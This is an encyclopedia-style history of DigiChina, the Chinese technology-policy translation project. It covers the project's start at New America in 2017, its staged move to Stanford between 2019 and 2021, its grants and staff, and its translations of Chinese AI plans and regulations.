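# DigiChina's move from New America to Stanford University

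## DigiChina at New America, 2017 to 2019

DigiChina is a project that translates Chinese technology policy documents into English and explains them. It began in 2017 at New America, a think tank in Washington, became a joint effort with Stanford University's new Cyber Policy Center in June 2019, and has published from Stanford since March 2021. DigiChina lists its main subjects as China's Cybersecurity Law and the rules under it, data governance, artificial intelligence (AI), and the official push for technological independence.

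The Chinese government publishes much of its technology policy, including laws, draft rules, development plans, technical standards and leaders' speeches, but few people in English-language policy debates can read these documents. As a result, people in Washington often say that nobody can know what China is doing on technology because it is all secret, according to Graham Webster, DigiChina's editor in chief, in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*. Webster granted that the political system is often opaque, but said that anyone who reads Chinese can learn a good deal about the government's plans from what it has published.

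*Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, by three DigiChina contributors (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018), pointed out that many Chinese technical standards work like regulation because auditors can hold companies to them, even though the standards are not formally binding. A reader who had only a faithful translation of such a standard would probably misjudge its force, so DigiChina published commentary alongside its translations from the start.

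### Origins and early contributors

The people who became DigiChina were already following these documents at separate think tanks, consultancies and universities. According to Webster, they worked together informally before approaching New America; Webster does not say who made the approach, or when. New America gave a similar account in a June 2018 press release, which DigiChina keeps on its website. It said the project "emerged organically" from a group of scholars and analysts and published its first work in July 2017.

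That month the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, asked for public comment on draft rules for "critical information infrastructure", the networks subject to special security duties under the Cybersecurity Law. Webster, Triolo and Creemers (2017) translated the draft as *Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations (Draft for Comment)* and posted it on China Copyright and Media, a site that Rogier Creemers already ran. DigiChina then published *China's Ambitious Rules to Secure 'Critical Information Infrastructure'* (2017) on 14 July, a commentary warning businesses that the draft still left officials wide discretion over which companies it covered.

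Creemers, whom Webster calls a cofounder, worked at the University of Leiden in the Netherlands and its Leiden Asia Centre. Paul Triolo was at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, and Samm Sacks was at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Elsa Kania signed the 2017 translations without naming an employer. By January 2018 she was at the Center for a New American Security, which is separate from New America despite the similar name. Webster was at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center.

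New America soon became a second affiliation for some of them. On its title page, *China's Cybersecurity Law One Year On* (Triolo, Sacks and colleagues, late 2017) lists New America alongside existing posts for Triolo, Webster and Creemers, but only the Center for Strategic and International Studies for Sacks. By May 2019 Sacks was also a New America fellow, according to Tai and Webster (2019) in the project's newsletter, *DigiChina Digest*. New America seems to have given the group a name and a place to publish, while other institutions still employed most of its members.

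Webster had trained as a journalist and then in East Asian studies, and had reported on technology from Beijing for CNET News. At Yale, from 2012, Webster mainly ran "Track 2" dialogues, unofficial meetings where American and Chinese experts and former officials discuss problems between their governments. During those years Webster also held a fellowship run partly by New America, and so already knew the think tank when the group came to it, though no source connects the fellowship to the group's arrival. Webster describes being "roped into" the project while at Yale and taking on the coordinating role to return to an old subject, technology and politics in China.

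The biographies differ on when Webster left Yale. DigiChina's *Graham Webster* says the Yale post ended in 2017, but in June 2018, in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, a body that advises Congress, Webster (2018) was still listed as a senior fellow at Yale as well as a fellow and coordinating editor at New America. The 2017 date probably marks a change of duties, since Lawfare's *Graham Webster* says that Webster moved to running Yale's programme on cyberspace and high technology after five years on the dialogues.

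### The 2017 AI plan

DigiChina became known for *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017), its English version of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017, sets goals for AI research, industry and regulation in three steps.

| By | Overall goal | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
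|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion RMB | Over 1 trillion RMB | First ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion RMB | Over 5 trillion RMB | First AI laws; capacity to assess AI security |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion RMB | Over 10 trillion RMB | More comprehensive laws, norms and policies |

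Creemers, Webster, Triolo and Kania translated the document, and John Costello, a fellow in New America's Cybersecurity Initiative, commented on their draft. The English text came out on 1 August, twelve days after the Chinese. The translators put words they had added in square brackets, took responsibility for any errors and gave an e-mail address for corrections. On the same day the four published *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), a commentary in three parts that did not agree with one another.

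Creemers saw the plan as a legacy of central planning, closer to a wish list than to a moonshot with one clear objective. Its drafters had included some phrases only to placate parts of the bureaucracy whose consent they needed. Creemers still thought foreigners should take the plan seriously, because Chinese officials spend political capital on such documents and would fund this one. Creemers also thought they should not mistake it for a scheme of world domination, because the planners were mostly thinking of problems at home, such as the cost of health care in an ageing country.

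Triolo and Webster traced the plan to the interests of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which they thought was losing influence and which stood to gain a new office to promote the plan. They doubted that government planners could lead a field in which private companies held the data and could pay for the best researchers. But they found the plan's attention to law and ethics "uncommonly foresighted".

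Kania took the ambition more seriously, describing the agenda as detailed and the funding as significant, and suggesting that China might in time surpass the United States. Kania also discussed the military side, which the other two parts hardly touched. The State Council wanted civilian and military institutions to share AI advances and AI to support command decisions.

The 2030 target drew the most attention abroad, but someone who knew only that line could not have chosen between these readings. The complete text let English readers check them against the plan itself. In it, the State Council conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms and trailed in high-end chips. It listed job disruption and privacy violations among the risks of AI. The text also includes sections on national defence and passages on regulation. Webster returned to the plan in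 the 2018 testimony and took a view closer to Creemers's. He said its drafters knew that changes in technology or markets might redefine success, and that analysts should spend more time on concrete events than on targets.

New America itself called this the first complete English translation. There is at least one other English version, the Foundation for Law and International Affairs' *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (fortyeridania, 2017), a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, linked to the commentary. In response, the commenter Wei Dai reported errors and awkward wording in DigiChina's translation and retranslated part of it. In an editor's note of October 2018, Webster wrote that the text had not changed since publication, apart from the plan's title ("New Generation" in place of "Next Generation")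 and the feedback address, so any mistakes Wei Dai had found were presumably still in it.

Other institutions used DigiChina's translation of China's AI plan. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research body of the US Department of the Air Force, reposted it under the heading *In Their Own Words*, with thanks to DigiChina, New America and Stanford. On a separate page, the institute described DigiChina as very useful to researchers on China and said the AI plan was of particular interest to its own readers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also translates Chinese technology documents, but a translators' note in its *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* refers readers to DigiChina's version of the plan instead of offering a new one. DataGovHub's *China AI Strategy*, a George Washington University summary of Chinese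 strategy, relies on the translation. Luong (2024) cited it in testimony to the commission that Webster had addressed six years earlier.

These copies and citations are evidence that analysts relied on the text, but hardly evidence that it changed anyone's decision. The text has stayed in use partly because the plan itself has remained relevant. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) began its account of Chinese AI governance with the plan's release. As late as April 2026, in *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the plan was one of the national programmes behind China's use of AI across industry and public services.

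### How the method settled

Over the following months the group kept to the same pattern, but members' roles varied. In September 2017, *China's Strategic Thinking on Building Power in Cyberspace* (Kania, Sacks and colleagues, 2017) presented a translation of an article from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading journal of theory. Triolo and Webster, who were also among the translators, wrote the introduction, and an appendix explained terms that the team had marked with an asterisk. The central term, *wǎngluò qiángguó*, needed explaining because its translation affects how far Xi Jinping's ambitions seem to reach. The four-character slogan can mean "cyber superpower" or, more modestly, "building China into a national power in cyberspace".

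By early 2018 the translations also listed an editor. Webster edited the next AI document, which Triolo and Kania had translated. A few months later Triolo edited a translation by Jeffrey Ding. Contributors were volunteers, and the project depended on the time their employers let them give it.

### The AI Initiative grant

In June 2018 DigiChina received $250,000 from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a joint research effort and grant-making fund of the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The initiative's director, Tim Hwang, explained the grant in a short notice, *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy*. He wrote that news media and policymakers were speculating widely about Chinese AI policy, but that international discussion often took place "in a vacuum", without access to what the Chinese government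 and others had published. DigiChina was translating those sources for researchers, journalists and commentators to use for free. Hwang wanted the money to go towards "significantly expanding" the archive over the coming years, but gave no target number of documents. He also invited new volunteers to write to Webster.

New America counted 12 scholars from 10 organisations among the project's published contributors at that point. Its list of AI work was short, with three translations:

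- the 2017 AI plan, in full;
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's three-year action plan for the AI industry, 2018 to 2020;
- excerpts from a white paper on AI standards.

The ministry's action plan showed DigiChina's readers how officials had turned the State Council's broad aims into numbers. Triolo and Kania's *Translation* (2018) gives the targets for 2020: Chinese speech recognition with an average accuracy of 96%, machine translation between Chinese and English above 85%, and medical imaging systems that detect more than 95% of certain common diseases. A month later, Triolo and Goodrich's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) described how the government was carrying out the AI plan. They noted that China's technology giants had been investing heavily well before the government set any targets, and that the bureaucracy was only now "lurching into motion".

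More than 30 companies, universities and institutes wrote the white paper under a government standards body. The excerpts in Ding's *Translation* (2018) include the paper's section on safety, where the drafters observed that developers may be unable to predict the risks of their own products, and that AI, unlike nuclear technology, can do harm without expensive infrastructure. They wanted designers to give AI systems goals consistent with the interests and ethics of most people. In their companion analysis, Ding, Triolo and Sacks noted that the drafters included no major civil society groups of the kind leading such discussions in the United States. The three thought that Chinese success in international standards bodies might weaken such groups' influence elsewhere.

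More AI translations followed the grant. DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* dates from after September 2018, and translations of two statements of principle appeared on 17 June 2019.

An industry alliance released a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline on 31 May. The technology ministry's think tank had helped to found the alliance, whose leading members included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. New America's *Translation* (2019) of the pledge includes a commitment that humans should be able to supervise an AI system and promptly take it over. According to the introduction, it was unclear whether all the members would sign.

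The second text had more official weight. A committee of experts under the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, issued eight principles for "responsible AI", from fairness and privacy to "agile governance". The committee used the last term to mean adjusting the rules as the technology changes and looking ahead to the risks of more advanced AI. New America published its *Translation* (2019) of the principles on the same day as the Chinese original. Its translation of the AI plan, which was many times longer, had taken twelve days.

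The translations had also become more careful. The Chinese word *ānquán* covers both safety, in the sense of avoiding accidents, and security against attack or loss of control. In 2017 the translators rendered the State Council's aim as "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI. The translation of the 2019 principles renders the same phrase as "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable", which preserves the ambiguity of the Chinese. Tai and Webster reported both new translations in that month's *Digest*, beneath the announcement that DigiChina now belonged jointly to New America and Stanford.

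## The transfer to Stanford, 2019 to 2021

Two weeks before that *Digest*, on 6 June 2019, New America (2019) announced in a press release that DigiChina would "become a joint effort" with Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance (GTG). GTG, which studies technology policy that involves both international security and economics, opened the same day. It was one of four programmes in the new Cyber Policy Center, part of Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI). New America did not say how the partners would share the costs, who would own the translations or how long the arrangement would last.

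DigiChina then moved in stages over more than two years, and its funding moved before its website.

| Date | What moved to Stanford | What New America kept |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | A share in running the project | The other share, the website and the newsletter |
| July 2020 | The main grant | The website and a place in the project's name |
| March 2021 | All new publications | The archive back to 2017 |
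| October 2021 | The archive | Old copies, without further updates |

### The joint project

The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's agenda for its launch day, *Securing Our Cyber Future* (2019), lists a morning on foreign interference in American elections and an afternoon with about an hour for each of the four programmes. Three of the five speakers in GTG's hour came from New America: its chief executive, Anne-Marie Slaughter, who appeared by video; Ian Wallace, the director of its Cybersecurity Initiative; and Webster. The other two were GTG's director, Andrew Grotto, who had been senior director for cybersecurity policy at the White House, and the deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Grotto and Webster presented what DigiChina's *Introducing the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance* calls the "Stanford-New America partnership".

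GTG thus had a working project on its first day, with nearly two years of translations, a newsletter and a network of outside contributors. DigiChina seems to have remained GTG's most visible work. *The Cyber Policy Center Turns Two* (2021), the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's review of its programmes, featured one recent publication for GTG, a DigiChina article on Chinese policy for data from cars. The centre also listed Twitter accounts for DigiChina and two of its own programmes, but none for GTG.

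In October 2019 the partners held a two-hour workshop at Stanford on AI and digital policy in China, attached to an HAI conference. Webster and Wallace each moderated a session, according to The Stanford Daily's *Experts discuss China's 'data sphere of influence'* (2019). The panellists differed on how far governments could agree on rules for data. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, said that China wanted to learn from European and Californian privacy law. Creemers was sceptical, arguing that governments' interests would decide whether their rules converged. Julia Voo, who directed research on Chinese cyber policy at Harvard's Belfer Center, described the American debate as "increasingly toxic" and said that people who voiced a moderate view of China risked their credibility.

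That month DigiChina also published its first special report, *AI Policy and China*, with work by 14 specialists. The group's earlier commentary had mostly focused on particular translated documents, but most of these articles started from a broader question. Lorand Laskai and Helen Toner asked whether China could develop its own technical base for AI, given the "stubborn dependencies" that Chinese experts saw behind the country's market success. Karman Lucero argued that government plans, combined with political tightening, were hindering AI governance.

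A second report, on ethics, governance and strategy, went more slowly. DigiChina lists only two articles from it. The first, from February 2020, is about how an ageing workforce both drives and limits automation. The second, from December, is about China's push for self-reliance.

### The first Ford Foundation grant

DigiChina's next large grant went to Stanford. In July 2020 the Ford Foundation, a large American philanthropy, approved $350,000 for the project for the two years to June 2022, which was $100,000 more than the AI Initiative had given in 2018. Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Cyber Policy Center's DigiChina Project* (2020) describes the grant as support for translating, collating and disseminating Chinese policy research. "Core support" usually means money for running a project in general, not tied to one agreed product.

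Webster said in the interview with the Stanford Cyber Policy Center that the grant would "keep the lights on for two years". In that time DigiChina planned to build an open database of documents in Chinese and English, with background entries on institutions, legal concepts and phrases. Hiring more editors and researchers would depend on further fundraising. The interview is undated, but Webster mentioned both Ford's support and the prospect of either "a second Trump Administration or a Biden Administration", so it probably took place between July 2020 and the result of that November's election.

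By then, more than 40 people, up from 12 in June 2018, had contributed to over 80 of the project's translations and analyses. The joint period accounts for only part of that growth, since the AI Initiative's grant came a year before the agreement with Stanford.

### The change of website

Stanford's introduction to the 2020 interview described DigiChina as housed within GTG "and in partnership with New America". DigiChina still used the joint name on the page for its AI reports when it added the December 2020 article. From March 2021, it published new work only at Stanford.

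New America explained this seven months later in a short notice dated 11 October 2021, *Visit digichina.stanford.edu for new and updated DigiChina publications* (2021). That month DigiChina had also republished its work dating back to 2017 on the Stanford site, and it would make any later corrections only there. New America called Stanford the project's "new home", but neither institution seems to have announced a formal end to the joint project.

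Sources give different dates for the move because they refer to different parts of it. According to Webster's Stanford biography, Webster brought DigiChina to Stanford in 2019. That date is correct for the partnership, but the publications moved nearly two years later. Someone who read only the subtitle of New America's notice, that DigiChina "is now based at Stanford University", might date the whole move to October 2021.

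The republished archive can also mislead readers about who did the early work. The translation of the 2017 AI plan now has a Stanford web address, although it came out almost two years before Stanford joined the project. DigiChina tags older pieces "Originally published at New America," and researchers who cite them need to check for the tag.

### Reasons for the move

In the June 2019 press release, Wallace said New America was proud of DigiChina, but "in order to achieve its potential we needed a university partner". He did not say what a university could provide that a think tank could not.

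In the 2020 interview, Webster explained the choice of Stanford more than the need to leave New America, calling the university "a powerhouse in Chinese studies and an epicenter of global digital development". New America had given similar reasons in 2019, citing FSI's standing in international studies and Stanford's position in Silicon Valley. Students who could read Chinese would have been an obvious attraction for a project that relied on volunteers, but neither Wallace nor Webster mentioned them.

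Money may have been another reason. In the press release Webster spoke of plans "to continue and expand" DigiChina's work, and a year later he spoke of keeping the lights on, so its survival may not have been assured. Neither Hwang nor New America's 2018 release gave an end date for that year's $250,000 grant from the AI Initiative. If DigiChina spent it at the yearly rate of the later Ford grant, the money would have lasted about 17 months, until late 2019, and the partners would have made their agreement with only a few months' funding left.

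In DigiChina's *AI and Digital Policy in China* (2019), however, the organisers of the October 2019 event still thanked the AI Initiative for its support. The grant had therefore probably not run out when New America turned to Stanford. Its approaching end could have been a reason to look for a partner, but no document connects the two.

There is some evidence that the Cybersecurity Initiative, DigiChina's host at New America, was also receiving less money from one of its main supporters. The Hewlett Foundation, a Californian philanthropy, gave it $500,000 over 24 months in November 2015, according to Hewlett Foundation's *New America* (2015). Its next two awards for New America's cybersecurity work were $50,000 over four months, in Hewlett Foundation's *New America* (2017), and $75,000 over 22 months, in Hewlett Foundation's *New America* (2018). The monthly amount fell from about $21,000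 under the 2015 award to about $3,400 under the 2018 award. A further $55,000, in Hewlett Foundation's *New America* (2019), was only for a project on diversity in digital security.

This is weak evidence about DigiChina. Hewlett did not earmark any of these grants for it, may have made other grants, and was not necessarily the initiative's largest funder in 2019. At most, one can infer that DigiChina's host may have had less general funding to spare.

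The German Marshall Fund (2020), another Washington think tank, announced on 8 April 2020 that Wallace had joined it as a senior fellow. This was ten months after the partnership began, so Wallace's departure cannot explain the agreement. It may have given New America less reason to keep its share of the project, but nobody involved has said so publicly. The Cybersecurity Initiative later closed. New America's *Programs* lists it among "former programs" but gives no date, so it is unclear whether the initiative closed before or after DigiChina's publications moved.

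New America, however, continued to work on the subject. In August 2021 Ford gave New America's International Security Program $250,000 for work on US-China policy and data governance, and it added $300,000 in 2023, according to Ford Foundation's *Core support for the International Security Program* (2021). Ford was willing to fund work on China at both institutions, so its grant to Stanford is not a sign that it had lost confidence in New America.

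The partnership seems to have come before Webster's own Stanford appointment. The list of speakers for the October 2019 event gives only two posts for Webster, the editorship of the joint project and the New America fellowship, and the title of research scholar at Stanford appears in later biographies. DigiChina may still have simply followed its editor to a new job, because the two institutions could have discussed the partnership and the appointment at the same time. According to Lawfare's biography, Webster was living in Oakland, California, at some point during the joint period.

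### Webster's new title and the remaining ties

Webster was DigiChina's coordinating editor at the launch in June 2019 and still had that title in October. By the 2020 interview, Webster was editor in chief. Neither institution seems to have explained the change. It may have made little difference to the work, since Webster was already running the project day to day.

Webster's current Stanford biography is slightly misleading because it puts both the coordinating editorship and the New America fellowship before the move in 2019. The October event listing is evidence that both continued for at least some months afterwards. The fellowship lasted longer than the coordinating editorship, as an older Stanford biography lists Webster as a research scholar and editor in chief at the Cyber Policy Center and also "a China digital economy fellow at New America". It is unclear when the fellowship ended.

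The two institutions also remained partners for a time after the publications moved. Kooperation international, a German portal on international research cooperation, reproduces what appears to be DigiChina's own earlier description of itself. In that text, DigiChina is already based at Stanford but "maintains partnerships" with the Leiden Asia Centre and "its former home at New America". DigiChina mentions neither partner in its current description.

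Sacks, who took part in the October 2019 event as a New America fellow, still has ties to both institutions. DigiChina's profile lists her as senior editor of DigiChina, a cyber policy fellow at New America, and a senior fellow at the Yale centre where Webster used to work.

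## Collection, staff and funding at Stanford since 2021

Since October 2021, readers have been able to search all of DigiChina's work on one Stanford website. It holds the new publications, the pieces that first appeared at New America, and part of an older database called China Copyright and Media. In DigiChina's *Work*, the site's index, readers can separate translations from analysis or choose one of seven subject tags:

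- algorithmic governance
- cross-border data transfer
- data governance
- e-CNY, China's digital currency
- military-civil fusion, the sharing of technology between civilian and military institutions
- personal information protection
- semiconductors

Two more tags mark items from New America and from the older database. AI has no tag, although it is one of the project's main subjects, and "algorithmic governance" covers only part of it. The 2017 AI plan is therefore easier to find by searching for its name.

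### The knowledge base

The index also separates articles from entries in a "knowledge base". One entry, still featured on DigiChina's home page, is a topic guide to the Personal Information Protection Law, China's main data privacy law. DigiChina (2021) compiled the guide just before the law took effect on 1 November 2021.

The guide includes English translations of four versions of the law, so readers can see when a clause was added or how its wording changed. Two scholars, Zhang Xinbao and Ge Xin, proposed a draft in October 2019. The first official draft followed a year later and the second in April 2021, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed the final text that August. DigiChina warns that the scholars' draft was never official, but includes it as a sign of the debate at the time.

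The guide also links to five related rules and standards, including draft rules on recommendation algorithms, and to seven DigiChina articles. In one, Jamie Horsley discusses how the law would apply to the Chinese state. In another, the legal scholar Zhou Hanhua describes more than 15 years of work that preceded the law. DigiChina also included a link to a competing translation by the website China Law Translate. NPC Observer, a site that tracks Chinese legislation, lists the guide as a recommended resource in its *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*.

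DigiChina does not seem to have kept the guide up to date. Its newest item is an October 2021 draft of rules for sending data abroad. Regulators brought in a full set of such rules in 2022 and replaced it in March 2024, as DigiChina explained in a later essay, *Moving Data, Moving Target*.

In the 2020 interview with the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, Webster described background entries that would help a broad audience understand Chinese legal language in context. The guide is closer to a reading list, and its users have to find the explanations in the linked articles. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), on how people in China discuss "agentic AI" (systems that take actions for a user), is nearer to the original idea, but it came out five years later.

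DigiChina links to the Chinese texts, and so has come close to the bilingual database that Webster planned. For example, the *Translation* (2023) of a national plan for a "Digital China", by Webster, Kevin Neville and two others, links to the government's own page and to an archived copy. Readers of Chinese can therefore check the English even if the government later changes or removes its page, but they have to move between websites to do so.

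### China Copyright and Media

During his doctoral and postdoctoral research, Creemers compiled China Copyright and Media, a database of Chinese legal and regulatory documents on media, intellectual property, ideology and technology. He translated most of the documents himself. More than 800 academic papers have cited the database, according to DigiChina, though it does not explain how it counted them. The database still attracts tens of thousands of visitors a year.

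DigiChina imported only part of the database. Much of the material has nothing to do with the internet, and DigiChina left that portion on the old site, which remains online as an archive but is no longer updated. A researcher interested in Chinese technology policy can probably work from the Stanford site alone, but one who studies propaganda or copyright more generally will still need the archive. DigiChina does not say how many documents it imported.

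Each imported translation has a label showing its origin. DigiChina is gradually standardising and correcting the older work, and promises to note any changes. Because New America's archive stays online, links from the many papers that cite it still work. However, the same translation may now exist in two versions, with corrections only in the one at Stanford.

### Editors and students

DigiChina does not seem to have built the larger staff that Webster hoped for in 2020. An April 2026 copy of the masthead, in DigiChina's *People*, lists only Webster, as editor in chief, and Johanna Costigan, a writer and researcher on Chinese technology, as editor-at-large. Publications usually give the title of editor-at-large to someone without daily duties. Sacks is not on the masthead, so the profile that calls her senior editor is probably out of date.

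Costigan was previously managing editor, according to DigiChina, so the project probably had a second editor with regular duties for a time, though the dates are unclear. MacroPolo's *Johanna Costigan*, a biography from her time as a senior editor at the Paulson Institute's think tank, already lists DigiChina among her past employers. In spring 2025, while on the Paulson Institute's staff, she contributed to DigiChina's *Forum* on a speech by Xi Jinping. By 2026 she was editing such forums with Webster, so she probably returned as editor-at-large in between. She and Webster may not work on DigiChina full time, since Webster also teaches and does research at Stanford and Costigan writes her own newsletter.

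Students have done some of the work that a larger staff might have done. Tianyu Fang, a student editor, wrote two issues of DigiChina's newsletter, *DigiChina Update*, with Webster in early 2023. The issues covered topics including the government's "crackdown" on technology companies and its rules for synthetic media, so Fang was writing analysis as well as editing. Another student editor, Yongjia Chen, was taking Stanford's master's degree in international policy, in which GTG teaches. At least one undergraduate, Steven Zhao, also worked with the project while studying economics and computer science. Stanford thus gave DigiChina access to students with relevant training, although they leave when they graduate and editors have to train new ones.

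The newsletter slowed down after its first year. DigiChina sent six issues in 2023, three of them in one week of April, but only two in 2024. The later issues mostly announced a single report, essay or forum, whereas the earlier ones by Webster and Fang had each reviewed several recent events. The editors may have had less time, or they may just have preferred longer pieces.

### Outside contributors and partners

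DigiChina still depends on people who work elsewhere. Its *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (2020) described DigiChina's contributors as spread across dozens of universities, policy institutes, civil society groups and companies. DigiChina's biography of Webster describes the job as leading a network of specialists from different organisations.

Forums are one way a small staff can use this network. For DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national goals to 2030, Costigan and Webster asked specialists what stood out about the government's approach to technology. Each specialist wrote a separate answer, so the editors did not have to reconcile their views in a joint text. The editors added more answers after publication. A translation requires closer work. Four people, including Webster, translated the 2023 "Digital China" plan, and Webster also edited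 the translation.

When DigiChina removed the Leiden Asia Centre and New America from its description, it also changed how it described its work. The older text, which survives in Kooperation international's *DigiChina*, said the project worked "primarily through translating and analyzing Chinese-language sources", while the new one lists "analysis, context, translation, and expert opinion". Translation is now less prominent, which fits the growing number of forums and reports.

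The change of wording does not prove that either partnership ended. Neither partner seems to have announced an end, and DigiChina may simply have shortened the text. The tie with Leiden was always partly personal, through Creemers, though Webster said in 2020 that other staff and student researchers there had also contributed. DigiChina still has an author profile of Creemers. It describes his own research project at the Leiden Asia Centre, on China and global cybersecurity, which the Dutch foreign ministry funds. Creemers could therefore keep contributing without a formal agreement between the two institutions, as could Sacks at New America.

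### From the Cyber Policy Center to CISAC

DigiChina has been part of GTG since 2019, but Stanford now associates GTG with a different part of FSI, the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). Webster's older Stanford biography placed DigiChina at the Cyber Policy Center, and the current one places it at CISAC. GTG's home page, *GTG Home*, is on CISAC's website.

Stanford does not seem to have announced or explained the change, and its websites are inconsistent. The Cyber Policy Center's site still includes a page for the project, *DigiChina*, under GTG. It also has *GTG About Page Refresh (Dec 2025)* (2025), which suggests staff were still updating the programme's pages there at the end of 2025. In April 2026 DigiChina's website still gave the Cyber Policy Center's name and address in its footer. Stanford may have moved GTG gradually, or let both centres claim it for a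 while.

A change in GTG's leadership may be part of the explanation. An older staff page, *GTG People*, lists Grotto as the sole leader, but he now leads the programme with Colin Kahl. Brookings' biography *Colin Kahl* describes Kahl as a senior fellow at CISAC and the director of FSI, and calls GTG "CISAC's" programme. It would make sense for GTG to move to the centre where its new co-leader had a post, but no public document connects the two events.

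The practical effect on DigiChina was probably small, since its editor, programme and parent institute stayed the same. Its position within the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance (GTG) has changed more since the launch. GTG now also runs projects on sharing the benefits of AI between countries and on how AI affects decisions in war and other crises, as well as an annual conference on technology in East Asia. DigiChina is the only project GTG lists under Chinese technology policy.

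### Funding since 2022

In November 2024 the Ford Foundation approved $485,000 for CISAC for September 2024 to August 2026. The foundation's *Core support for the Center for International Security and Cooperation* gives the purpose as encouraging "better-informed policy positions on the global implications of advanced technology in China". Unlike the 2020 grant, it does not mention DigiChina.

| | 2020 grant | 2024 grant |
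|---|---|---|
| Named beneficiary | The Cyber Policy Center's DigiChina project | CISAC |
| End date | June 2022 | August 2026 |
| Total | $350,000 | $485,000 |
| Average per year | $175,000 | $242,500 |

The grant was probably at least partly for DigiChina. Its stated purpose is very close to DigiChina's, and DigiChina now says that its major funding "comes from the Ford Foundation" and calls the AI Initiative's support "earlier". But CISAC could have used some or all of the grant for other research on Chinese technology.

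If the whole grant went to DigiChina, the project's yearly income from Ford was 39% higher than under the 2020 grant, before adjusting for inflation. This would still be a modest budget for a project with two editors and may help explain why the in-house team stayed small. The grant would also be the earliest dated sign of DigiChina's link with CISAC, more than a year before GTG revised its page on the Cyber Policy Center's site.

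It is unclear who paid for DigiChina in the 26 months between the two grants. The project kept working and published all six of its 2023 newsletters in this period, so it must have had some support. Ford may have made another grant or given Stanford more time to spend the first one. Stanford may also have paid some of the costs. DigiChina credits no major funder other than Ford and the AI Initiative, which makes a large grant from elsewhere less likely.

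It is also unclear whether Ford renewed its support after August 2026. DigiChina was still active shortly before the grant was due to end. It invited specialists to discuss that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai for its *Forum*.

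## Work on Chinese AI policy from Stanford, 2021 to 2026

DigiChina continued to translate Chinese AI rules after its publications moved to Stanford, but it has done less since 2023. The draft rules on generative AI that it translated in April 2023 seem to be the last AI regulation it translated itself. For several later texts, other organisations supplied the translation and DigiChina added commentary.

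| Chinese text | English version by | DigiChina's commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Draft rules on recommendation algorithms, August 2021 | DigiChina | Forum with 3 specialists |
| Final rules on recommendation algorithms, December 2021 | DigiChina | List of changes from the draft |
| Draft rules on generative AI, April 2023 | DigiChina | Forum with 10 specialists |
| Final rules on generative AI, July 2023 | China Law Translate | A mention in the next forum |
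| Scholars' draft of an AI law, August 2023 | Concordia AI | Forum with 5 specialists |
| Official report of Xi Jinping's remarks on AI, April 2025 | CSET | Forum with 8 specialists |

### Rules on recommendation algorithms

On 27 August 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products an app shows each user. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2021) translated the whole draft that day, a month before the deadline for comments, as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*.

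The same day, DigiChina published *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), a forum with short comments by Helen Toner of CSET, Creemers and Triolo. Toner used the example of Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, to ask how companies could comply. The draft would let users see and delete the tags an app had attached to them. But tags are only a small part of how Douyin picks videos, and a user's viewing history matters at least as much. Toner thought users who objected would probably have to turn off personalisation altogether, which few would want to do.

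Creemers noted that the rules would cover companies but not the government's own algorithms. He also pointed out that the largest ordinary fine, 30,000 yuan (about $4,600), was trivial for companies of this size. The figure came from a 1996 limit on the fines ministries could impose, and Creemers expected it to rise.

The CAC and three other agencies issued the final rules on 31 December. Ten days later, Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) published an English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. Creemers had updated the translation of the draft, and Webster listed five changes from the draft. Regulators had, for example, added protections for older users and a ban on algorithmically generated fake news, but removed a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags". Webster's list omitted the increase in the maximum fine to 100,000 yuan,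 which Creemers had predicted.

Seven weeks after publishing the translation, DigiChina corrected the year it gave for the rules taking effect. Another error remains in Article 3, where the English puts local regulators in charge of "nationwide" coordination within their own areas. The word "nationwide" does not appear there in the Chinese text, which DigiChina printed below the translation.

The final rules also require companies whose algorithms could sway public opinion to register them within ten working days of starting a service and submit a self-assessment. The CAC used this filing system again when it regulated chatbots.

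### The draft rules on generative AI

On 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that generate text, images, audio, video or code. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated all 21 articles as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. DigiChina announced the translation in its newsletter on 12 April.

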